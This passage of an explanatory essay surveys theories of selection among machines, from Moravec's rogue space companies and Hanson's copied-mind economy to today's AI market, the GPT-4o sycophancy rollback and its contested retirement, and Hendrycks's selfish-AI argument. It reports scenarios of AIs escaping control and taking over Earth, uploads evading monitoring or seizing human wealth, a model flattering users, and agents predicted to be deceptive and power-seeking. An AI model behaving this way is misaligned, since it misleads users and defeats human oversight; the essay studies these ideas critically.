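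Miller and Drexler also saw that a software market could work differently from a human one. When a clever way of running a shop makes money, the shopkeeper, not the method, keeps the money. In what they called a direct market, a successful program keeps its earnings, uses them to buy more computing power and can copy itself with small changes. Customers still choose which programs succeed, but those programs now pay for their own copying. Miller and Drexler admitted that this is closer to "social darwinism" than human societies are.

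Miller and Drexler saw how such a system could go wrong in Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat in which rules of thumb competed for computing time by rating one another's "interestingness." One rule reached the top score by listing itself as a creator of whatever other rules had rated interesting. Miller and Drexler proposed a currency that programs can't create. A ring of programs that only reward one another must still pay outsiders for computing time, so it eventually goes broke. They expected the money to come ultimately from people if the market was open to the human economy.

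The remedy works only while someone else owns the computers. If the ring owned chip factories and power plants, it could keep trading indefinitely without human customers.

Buyers must also be able to tell a productive machine from one that mainly multiplies. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines are mutants that multiply unusually fast, and when buyers can't reliably distinguish them from the others, prices no longer direct resources to the right uses. Selection for replication can therefore begin inside a market even when everyone follows its rules.

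### Divisions that outlive their companies

In Moravec's other scenario for machines escaping human control, companies move research into space for ordinary business reasons. He expected high taxes on large, dangerous facilities to push companies off the Earth, while competition for customers forced them to take on ever larger research projects. A company would send an asteroid a small "seed", which would use local material and sunlight to grow into a research division. The division would send home new product designs and receive reports on what customers liked.

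If the parent company then failed, its division would face what Moravec called "enforced freedom." He described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife." The division would still carry the laws that voters had built into it, but those laws would rarely apply and would matter less as the division rewrote itself.

Moravec used the name "Exes" for both such ex-companies and ex-humans. Under his proposed rules, people who wanted to turn themselves into powerful robots would have to give up their vote, their pension and their right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money for a home in space, where they could change themselves as they liked.

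An ex-company is feral, like Lem's flies. It survives by using abilities that customers once paid for, such as inventing things and building a factory out of an asteroid. Consumers who reject a company's products can close its shops on Earth, but oddly, this can also set its most capable machinery free.

Moravec did not explain why nobody would take the division over. A self-sustaining laboratory would be valuable, and a bankrupt firm's creditors would normally want to sell it. But his scenario requires only that a few divisions go free. If 1,000 companies each had a division in space, 2% of the companies failed each year, and creditors recovered 19 of every 20 divisions from the failed companies, one division would still go free each year.

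### Growing, absorbing and rebuilding

The Exes would trade inventions, skills and whole personalities. Moravec expected them to use their superintelligent foresight to settle most disputes through compromises, joint ventures or mergers. He told Platt that war would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces." Exes would also remember how billions of others had behaved, so each would benefit from a good reputation. Miller and Drexler's productive and wary traders behave in the same way.

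No court would protect weak Exes. An Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbors would probably be "eaten," and its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts would serve another's goals. Small differences in growth rates could decide which Exes absorbed others. An Ex that grew by 12% a year would be six times as large after a century as one that started at the same size and grew by 10%. Newcomers from Earth would be in particular danger, and some might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, as students do with employers.

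Exes would spread "less by reproduction than reconstruction." An animal species can't switch to an iron skeleton, because it evolves in small steps and the animals at each step have to survive. Engineers can change a material or component all at once and keep the design, as when bridge builders replaced stone with iron but kept the arch, or radio makers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors but kept a circuit design. An Ex would redesign itself in this way repeatedly.

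An Ex that redesigned every part of itself could lose everything it cared about. Moravec therefore suggested that Exes might divide their minds into a detailed design, which they would change often, and a constitution of general principles, which they would hardly ever change. Ex-companies would probably keep much of company law in their constitutions, and ex-humans much of human decency. Occasionally an Ex would alter its constitution slightly or adopt part of another's, and the more effective constitutions would slowly become more common.

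Moravec wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter" even among beings that design themselves, because they could not predict the future well, especially where it involved things more complex than themselves. Testing prototypes would reveal only short-term problems. Exes that made big mistakes would perish, and a lucky few that chose mostly well would found later generations.

His conclusion requires more copying than his phrase about reconstruction suggests. Suppose that 500 Exes have cautious constitutions and 500 have reckless ones, and that 10% of the cautious and half of the reckless perish each century. After five centuries, 295 cautious and 16 reckless Exes remain. The cautious share has risen from 50% to 95%, but more than two-thirds of the population is gone. Without copying, this process can only remove bad constitutions. In Moravec's account, large Exes sometimes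 divide or found colonies, which provides some copying. If the survivors fill the empty territory with colonies that share their constitutions, all three of Lewontin's conditions hold.

Absorption makes it harder to measure fitness by counting copies. An Ex that absorbs 90 neighbors of its own size and never divides has no offspring, yet its constitution governs 91 territories. The share formula still works if it is applied to matter and energy instead of machines. But absorption also destroys variation, and if one Ex absorbed all the others, selection among Exes would stop. Moravec expected their diversity to increase, which requires new kinds to arise faster than large Exes absorb small ones.

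Moravec told Platt that intelligence would be the most useful trait in this contest, so Exes would shrink their working parts and use the material saved to build better brains. Lem had imagined the opposite outcome on Regis III, where small, stupid machines beat clever ones. Neither had any evidence from machines that compete in this way.

### Why the Exes might come back

At this point in Moravec's scenario, the Exes have harmed nobody on Earth, but he expected them to use up the nearby materials in space quickly. The Earth has roughly 2,500 times as much mass as the whole asteroid belt, so it would be an attractive source of material once the asteroids ran out. He imagined a sphere of thinking machinery spreading toward the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless."

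Moravec proposed that the clauses requiring companies on Earth to act together against rogues could be extended into a planetary defense. He also thought competition would make machines develop faster in space than in "Earth's tame economy," which would put the defenders at a disadvantage. In his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that the future belongs to the "wild" intelligences beyond human constraints.

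This didn't distress Moravec, who hoped that humanity's mechanical descendants would be interested enough in their origins to recreate human civilization as a simulation. Selection gives no reason to expect that, because an Ex that used its resources on such a simulation would have less left for competing with its neighbors. He might answer that a respect for origins could survive in the constitutions, but only Exes with resources to spare would keep it.

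### The four questions

| | Robot industries in a free marketplace | Programs in a direct market | Exes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on copying? | The companies that order and build machines | The programs themselves | The Exes, which mostly rebuild themselves instead |
| Whose wants define success? | Those of paying customers, more and more of them machines | Those of paying customers, ultimately people | Nobody's, though an Ex that trades must please its partners |
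| Who supplies the resources? | Whoever sells land, energy and materials | The owners of the computers, for a fee | The sun, the asteroids and weaker neighbors |
| Would the lineage continue if humans stopped buying? | Yes, if machines earn enough to buy from one another | Only if the programs came to own their computers | Yes |

Robot industries would remain under market selection even after the last human tenant had lost his land, because each machine would still need a paying customer. Among the Exes, selection would act mainly through replication, though they would also trade. A government could tax machine income or reserve farmland even after rents had begun to rise, as long as it could still enforce its laws, but people would have to act on a space division before its launch. They could, for instance, make every division depend on chips from Earth, as NASA's lunar factory would have,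 so that it could not run for long after its parent company failed.

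## Robin Hanson's economy of copied minds

Moravec's Exes leave human customers behind by going into space. The economist Robin Hanson describes uploads, or software copies of human brains, that would stay in the economy and spend their earnings on copies of themselves, much as programs would in Miller and Drexler's direct market. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), engineers learn how each small part of a brain behaves, scan a whole brain and run a model of it on a computer. They don't need to understand how the parts produce thought, just as a programmer can move old software to a new computer without rewriting it. An upload would act like the person it came from and could do the same work.

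Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive before anyone could write human-level AI from scratch. As of late 2026, AI is far ahead of brain emulation, so uploads now look unlikely to come first. But his main argument requires only that workers be cheap to copy, and his later growth model covers any machine that can replace a person.

### The lawyer who copies herself

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are high, she doesn't need a sponsor, because the copy can repay a loan for its computer.

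A lawyer who reasons like this will keep agreeing to be copied until the wage falls to the lowest she would accept. Hanson thought a few such lawyers would be enough to lower wages for the whole profession. Many other lawyers would lose their work even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large share of those still practicing could be copies of the same person.

In an invented version, the daily wage in dollars is 1,000 ÷ the number of copies, and running a copy costs $10 a day.

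| Copies | Daily wage | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50.00 | $40.00 |
| 50 | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| 83 | $12.05 | $2.05 |
| 100 | $10.00 | $0 |
| 125 | $8.00 | −$2.00 |

Copying is profitable until there are 100 copies, and then it stops. If cheaper computers cut the cost of a copy to $5 a day, copying would continue until there were 200 copies, and the wage would fall to $5.

Suppose a second type of upload does the same work but also needs $2 a day for leisure. If it were the only type, it would stop at 83 copies. But the first type keeps copying itself until the wage falls to $10 a day, which is $2 less than each copy of the second type needs. Even if no one objects to leisure, the second type disappears when its savings run out, because its copies can no longer pay for their computers.

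Leisure survives if it raises earnings by more than it costs. If the same $2 of rest made an upload 25% more productive, that upload would earn $12.50 whenever the others earned $10, and its type would spread. Hanson therefore expected uploads to give up "frills" that add too little to long-term productivity, but not to become as poor as possible.

Hanson expected selection to favor whatever brings a lineage of uploads the highest long-term financial return. Uploads who were too reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a small share of wealth and population. Those who made too many copies because they liked the company would be numerous for a while and then run out of money. An upload may copy itself, as a replicator does, but the copy lasts only while someone pays for its work, so this is still market selection.

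A market in uploads differs from a market in mowers because uploads have values, which their copies inherit. Human values change slowly under selection because children take decades to grow up and often disagree with their parents. An upload's copy is an adult who can start work at once, with exactly the same values as the original. Hanson therefore thought that Darwinian evolution of values could again keep pace with a changing world. He expected the winners to value life even when it was hard, to take risks with their copies, and to regard the loss of one as little worse than forgetting a drunken party.

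### From one profession to a whole economy

The 1994 essay explained this in words, for one trade at a time. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson built a model of a whole economy in which machines can do human jobs. In its simplest form:

output = technology × labor^α × capital^β × computers^γ

In Hanson's model, labor means human workers plus any machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines cost too much, so all labor is human and wages rise with output per person. Once a machine worker earns back its price, investors keep adding machine workers until they earn no more than other computers do. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices. The model requires only that investors get their money back, either by owning the machines or through debts that free machines repay. When a reader asked in 1998 why he had assumed slavery, Hanson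 replied on a mailing list that he hadn't, and that the results were the same either way.

The growth rate comes from a second formula:

growth = (technology growth + α × population growth + γ × rate at which computers get cheaper) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He let technology improve by 1% a year, the human population grow by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. Before machine workers become profitable, growth is (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) ÷ 0.48, or 4.3% a year. Afterward, computers supply the labor, so labor's 0.25 moves from α to γ. Growth rises to (1 + 9.4) ÷ 0.23, or about 45% a year, while wages halve every two years.

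In a more detailed version, Hanson explained why machines could help workers for a long time before this happened. Each job done well makes the other jobs more valuable, so a machine that takes over one job raises the pay for the rest. Wages rise while machines do a few jobs and can fall once they do most of them. He allowed one exception. If rich people insist on human waiters, for instance, human wages can keep rising with the economy.

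### A society of clans

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the society that would result. Hanson predicts that most uploads would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the available jobs, with each person's copies forming a clan. Uploads would be workaholics on the level of Olympic medalists, and almost all would earn within about a factor of four of the cost of renting their computers. Scarce talent would no longer earn higher pay, because a brilliant lawyer would be as easy to copy as a janitor.

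These low wages depend on two assumptions, according to a passage that Econlib, an economics website, quoted when the book was released. Enough uploads must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not organize to avoid competing with one another. The second assumption matters in the invented example, where total wages are always $1,000. A clan that controlled all the copying would keep $800 a day with 20 copies and nothing with 100, so it would stop copying well before it reached 100 unless other clans could do the same work.

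Even competing clans might hold wages slightly above running costs. In comments on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained that a clan pays to train its members and takes part of their wages in return. If the clan needs $1 a day from each copy, copying stops at 90 and the wage stays at about $11. A reader objected that a copy facing deletion would break its contract with the clan and work for less. Hanson answered that such contracts would be enforceable and that clans without them would go bankrupt. Copies that broke their contracts could still win while their old training remained useful, but nobody would pay to train their successors.

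### Who orders the copies

These minds could multiply at the request of several different parties, and each would favor different traits.

| Who orders the copies | What they want | Traits that spread |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Copies whose lives seem worth living | Contentment with little, calm about deletion |
| Lenders | Repayment | Earning power, reliability, adaptable values |
| Employers | Work worth more than it costs | Skill, stamina, getting along with a team |
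| Owners | Profit and control | Skill, obedience |

If uploads can refuse to be copied, selection favors minds that find life at the going wage acceptable. If uploads are owned, an owner could keep copying a mind that hated its existence, as long as it did its work. Lenders would speed up the change in values through what Darwin called methodical selection, by seeking out the most promising candidates instead of waiting for the others to go broke.

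### Caplan's docile uploads

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan thinks that owners would do the ordering. Reviewing the book for Econlib in June 2016, he asked why uploads wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, who serve their employers without complaint. Caplan's fuller argument, from July 2016, has five steps:

1. Most people would not regard uploads as human, and neither would the law.
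2. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and what conditions the copies live in, so slavery would be an option.
3. Morals and law aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know how much each worker can do.
4. Copying solves that problem. An owner can run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and demand as much from all the others.
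5. Human control would last, because owners would breed uploads for docility, like farm animals.

Caplan concluded that a large majority of uploads would be "effectively slaves with little human personality." He doubts that they would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans.

Hanson replied in several posts. In *Caplan Debate Status* (2016), he pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless someone scanned them by force. This protects only the first generation. In *The Future of Slavery* (2016), Hanson conceded that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill every job for which slaves were more efficient. The extent of slavery would then depend on how many such jobs there were.

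Hanson thought few uploads would be enslaved. He argued that total control enforced by pain suits work like rowing a galley or picking cotton, but works poorly for complex jobs, where workers have to show initiative and can easily sabotage the result. For most jobs, an investor could make the same money by lending to a free upload, who would be better motivated. Hanson also found that psychologists associate docility most strongly with neuroticism, which makes workers less productive. His historical evidence is weaker, and the economist Bradley Hansen objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some of it was wrong.

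Caplan answered on his blog, Bet On It, that studies of motivation mostly cover workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they did complex work quickly in fear of their lives. But uploads would be hard for an owner to monitor. One of Caplan's readers, Peter McCluskey, noted that if an owner checked on fast uploads once a day, the uploads would experience a few years between checks. At a thousand times human speed, the gap would be almost three years.

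Hanson also argued that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves. If an upload earns $10 a day and costs $10 a day to run, an owner who spends 50 cents a day on supervision loses money. But if fear made a slave 10% more productive, the slave would earn $11, the owner would make 50 cents, and slaves would multiply until free uploads could no longer cover their running costs. A small difference in productivity would therefore decide which economist was right, and neither could measure that difference.

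Docility might also spread without slavery, since employers of free uploads would prefer obedient ones too if they needed less supervision. The uploads that outcompete others in Hanson's scenario work most of their waking hours, spend little on themselves and accept deletion calmly, so they already somewhat resemble Caplan's docile uploads. The two economists disagree more sharply about safety. Caplan expects docile uploads to pose no threat to humans, while Hanson warned in 1994 that treating uploads as property would be especially unwise, because sharply segregated groups, including slaves, have often rebelled.

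### Shulman's self-sacrificing copies

Uploads might also obey one another. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favor groups of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some people would join because they think survival through a close copy is as good as ordinary survival, and others because, like soldiers, they care more about a cause than about surviving.

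Such a group could save a copy of a worker at her most alert. For each short task, it would start a copy from that saved state and delete that copy afterward, so nobody would work tired. Shulman thought this could multiply output severalfold. The group could also try out teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best pupils and delete the rest. Uploads who cared about their own survival would try to escape.

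If a group got twice as much work out of each computer, it could sell for $5 what another upload must sell for $10. An upload who refused deletion could not pay for its computer at that price. A group with shared goals could also limit its own copying, which would keep the price of its best workers high enough to pay for further experiments without needing patents.

A disloyal copy that multiplied freely could ruin its group, as the mutant particles ruined Lewontin's mold. To prevent this, Shulman proposed replacing every copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. Any change in a copy's values would disappear with that copy, leaving no heritable variation within the group for selection to act on.

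In *Shulman On Superorgs*, another post on his blog, Hanson objected that this would also destroy much of what the copies learned. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to combine in one mind. He thought contracts could provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. For example, an upload could agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay its costs. Hanson also noted that teams and firms share values more fully than nations do, so he saw no reason to expect such groups to become enormous.

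They hardly differ on deletion. In *The Age of Em*, most work is done by "spurs," copies that work on a task for perhaps an hour and then end or retire. According to the book's introduction, uploads would ask themselves "Do I want to remember this?" rather than whether they should die.

Shulman also considered competition outside the market, where customers would not decide the winner. A country of self-sacrificing uploads might launch a first strike even if retaliation would destroy 90% of them, because it could soon replace the dead. But he thought such uploads' loyalty could also help enforce peace. Rival groups could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory and regularly restore them to saved states, so that neither side could use what the inspectors had learned to attack the other. If the groups then formed a single world authority, it could limit copying and end the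 competition.

### Humans with capital and humans with wages

These uploads can put humans out of work without attacking them. In Hanson's growth model, how a person fares depends on where his income comes from. Suppose that two people each receive $50,000 a year when machine workers begin to pay for themselves. One earns wages, and the other receives a fixed share of the economy's output. After six years of Hanson's growth, the first earns $6,250 and the second receives about $740,000. The second person has to reinvest a good part of his income to keep his share. If he spent it all from the start, his income would stay near $50,000 and his share of the growing economy would shrink.

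Hanson expects humans as a group to resemble retirees, with a falling share of the world's wealth but a rapidly growing amount of it. Caplan sums this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots," after the economist Julian Simon, who was optimistic about growth. *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, on the news site ThinkProgress, replied that the real division is between capital and labor. That description is better because a human with no capital would compete with the robots for the same wages while still needing food and a home. Even shareholders would suffer if rents rose faster than their income, as in Moravec's free marketplace.

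In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify, for example by selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares. He expected many wouldn't, and preferred taxing uploads to banning them. The tax would compensate people who lost their wages. He admitted that, counted per copy, the tax would transfer money from the poor to the relatively rich.

All of this assumes that uploads would respect human property. Hanson hopes they would, because they would rely on the same courts and banks as humans, and robbing one group of owners would endanger the rest. Caplan replied in his June review that even if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over one human year would be about 40%. That figure requires roughly 100 generations in a year. If uploads ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations,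 and the chance would be 18%. This is still far too high, and Hanson did not claim otherwise. After a debate with Caplan, he wrote in a comment on Econlib in October 2016 that he had meant to put the chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year at 30% at most.

### The four questions

| | Hanson's free uploads | Caplan's docile uploads | Shulman's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on copying? | The uploads, if someone will pay for the computers | Their human owners | The group |
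| Whose wants define success? | Those of whoever pays for their work, mostly other uploads | Those of owners and their customers | Those of customers, unless the group turns to force |
| Who supplies the resources? | Employers and lenders | The owners | Customers, or conquered rivals |
| Would the lineage continue if humans stopped buying? | Yes, if uploads earn enough from one another | Only if their owners found other customers | Yes |

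Free uploads would remain under market selection even if they had hardly any human customers. In an Econlib comment on Caplan's review, Hanson wrote that an economy near subsistence mostly produces what its workers need to survive, which for uploads means computers, energy and cooling. Humans would have more power as owners than as customers, since they could refuse to rent out their computers. But if a computer company's shareholders called a meeting with 30 days' notice, uploads running a thousand times faster than humans would have the equivalent of 82 years to prepare.

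## Leading AI models today: designed by a few firms, chosen by buyers

Hanson's uploads would decide for themselves whether to make another copy. The leading AI models of late 2026 are also used by paying customers, but the companies that own them decide which models to build, how many copies to run and when to retire them. Buyers, investors and governments influence those decisions.

### From parameters to products

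To build a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, engineers first choose the network's structure, the data and the training method. Training then sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company behind ChatGPT trains its models. It starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on good answers written by people or by existing models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, several reward signals rate the answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Each signal measures something the company wants, such as accuracy, safety or whether users like the answer.

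These ratings sort answers rather than models, and they change how a single model responds, much as a teacher's marks change how a pupil writes. A single model is not a population, so Lewontin's conditions don't apply, and this level is design even though no engineer sets the model's individual numbers.

Sorting begins when staff choose what to release. OpenAI's staff test many small changes to training separately, then combine the promising ones into a candidate model. They run the candidate through sets of test questions, check it for safety and spend time talking to it, which they call "vibe checks." Finally, they run an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and habits. The staff drop some changes and carry the successful ones into later versions, so Lewontin's conditions hold. This is close to methodical selection, but unlike the Saxon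 sheep specialists, the staff also design the candidates.

Buyers affect how many copies of a model run, because a company puts a popular model on more computers. They also affect later models, because their money pays for training. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole has. Investors select among firms and can look further ahead than customers, so they may fund a firm whose models few customers have bought yet.

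Governments mostly remove models from a market rather than choose the best one. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it made changes. The threat of removal also affects design, since firms would rather comply in advance.

| Level | What varies | Who or what decides | Sorting or design? |
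|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The parameters of one model | Reward signals that staff choose | Design, with automatic adjustment |
| Development | Candidate changes and candidate models | Staff, partly guided by test users | Sorting of variants that staff designed |
| Market | Released models | Users and businesses | Sorting |
| Finance | Firms | Customers and investors | Sorting of a very small population |
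| Regulation | Models on sale in a country | Governments | Removal of some models, and limits on design |

### A few firms and their shares

Epoch AI tracks five of the top AI developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses a broader measure that counts developers whose models are among the best for their price. That count rose from two to eight in three years. The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning a few sellers dominate it, but also finds that a model usually remains among the best for its price for only a few months.

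Market shares depend on what one counts. In 2026, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below half for the first time, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, published that June. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), a Russian news report, cites the research firm Sensor Tower's figures of 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude. ChatGPT had 1.1 billion users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Dividing each service's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, so a person who uses two chatbots is probably counted twice.

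Another estimate puts ChatGPT much further ahead. According to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), the firm Graphite counted 76 billion visits to six chatbots in September 2026, of which 61 billion were to ChatGPT. Both estimates could be right if ChatGPT's users open it much more often than users of rival chatbots open theirs.

Among businesses, the order is different. Ramp, which helps firms manage expenses, can see which AI companies its customers pay. In April 2026, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian found early in 2026 that 16% of businesses paid both companies, up from 8% a year before.

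Revenue is probably the best guide to a model's fitness, because it pays for successors and many chatbot users pay nothing. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic make up most of the frontier market, and cites an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year as of June 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Sellers also compete on price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price of a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September.

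Luck, which Alchian stressed, matters even more when there are only five or eight firms. One failed training run or lawsuit could eliminate one of five leading firms, however good its designs were.

### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user "sycophancy". According to OpenAI's later account, users' approval contributed to the problem at two stages.

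The first was training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Feedback from the buttons probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

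In a hypothetical case, a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give either of two answers. A new signal can change which one it gives.

| | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The frank answer scores higher as long as the ratings count for less than a third of the total. Above a third, training makes the model flatter the user, although nobody at the company wanted flattery and the flattering answer still scores lower on the main signal.

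In the second stage, OpenAI chose what to release. The candidate did well on the company's test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI did not require models to pass a specific test for sycophancy before release. The company decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

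OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday its staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night they changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A thumbs-up records only whether someone liked an answer at the time, so it doesn't measure whether he was later glad he had acted on it.

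As in the third case of designs A and B, buyers mistook the worse design for the better one. Here the mistake lasted only days, because staff were watching and could reverse it. If OpenAI had waited for customers to leave, it might have waited a long time, since those who tried the new version had preferred it. The company also changed how it selects models, promising to test for sycophancy before launch and to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

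### A model that some users would not give up

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that the older models disappeared from a customer's account as soon as it received GPT-5. Many users complained, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4o would return for paying customers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it." He also called suddenly removing models that people relied on "a mistake," in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

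The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a declining product by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Market selection usually works through exit, but OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users complained, within about a day and before many subscriptions could have lapsed.

Users gave different reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found that 27% expressed an emotional attachment, such as companionship. Other users had built their work around the model's particular behavior and had to start again. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts and concluded that users do not necessarily see a newer version as a replacement for an older one. Both studies cover people who chose to join a campaign,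 so they can't be used to estimate how common such feelings were among all users.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025, 0.1% would be 700,000. OpenAI had made users less likely to choose the model. Only paying customers could select it, it was no longer the default, and, as Wu notes, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. Usage therefore depended on the company's decisions as well as customers' preferences.

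Some of GPT-4o's traits reappeared in later models. OpenAI said that the complaints "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a warmer personality and more control over tone. Staff read what customers missed and built similar traits into the new models, rather than copying GPT-4o. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, itself left ChatGPT the following March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

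Two versions of GPT-4o from 2024 remain available to software developers until January 14, 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut them down. The campaign most wanted the last ChatGPT version, which Wu reports OpenAI withdrew from developers in February 2026. According to OpenAI's schedule, some developers may be able to keep a model running past its shutdown date by paying for dedicated computers. A rich enough customer might therefore preserve a design that the rest of the market has dropped, but only if OpenAI agrees.

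The episode also suggests that a model can last longer because people become attached to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Users' attachment kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, and this didn't require the model to have a wish to survive.

### Hendrycks and the degrees of Darwinism

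In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition of this kind will produce selfish AI. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ, later ones inherit features from earlier ones, and companies keep and copy those that do best. Hendrycks argued that natural selection usually favors selfishness and that firms and armed forces would have to use the most effective AI agents to beat their rivals. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he predicted that such agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints."

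In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to this argument, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions but deny that the conclusion follows. They rely on a 2009 book by Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He compares evolving populations along several dimensions, and they range from clear cases, such as most animal species, to marginal ones, such as empires. Some empires grow at the expense of others, but they do not have offspring in any clear sense.

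Several of these dimensions separate AI from animals:

- **Copying.** Natural selection works best when copying is accurate but occasionally goes wrong. Boudry and Friederich point out that Hendrycks does not say where the mutations in AI would come from. A computer can copy a model's parameters exactly, so most new variation comes from engineers.
- **Size of the steps.** Species mostly change through small variations, whereas a company can replace an entire design at once.
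- **Smoothness.** In a clear case, a small change in an organism makes a small difference to its success. The April update is an example of the opposite, since changes that looked harmless separately were harmful together.
- **Reasons for success.** In a clear case, success depends on an organism's own features. GPT-4o owed some of its popularity to being the default, and Willison observed that many people never chose anything else.
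- **Inheritance.** Animals inherit almost everything from their parents, but AI companies, like other firms, borrow from one another.

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they try it, so the variation isn't random. People also decide which variants to keep, and this matters more, because a breeder choosing among random variants would still get different results from natural selection.

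Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The three conditions define it broadly enough to include dog breeding, but the claim that it produces selfishness is true mainly of blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks mentions this distinction in an appendix and sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biology but think the distinction is crucial for forecasting how AI will behave.

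### Dogs, airliners and reactors

Competition under domestication can favor the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding, and most breeds became friendly as a result. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals because humans decide which systems to develop and release. People designed GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers also try to remove signs of deceit or power-seeking, which should put systems with those traits at a disadvantage. An army that bred AI to kill would get dangerous machines, but because people had selected for that trait.

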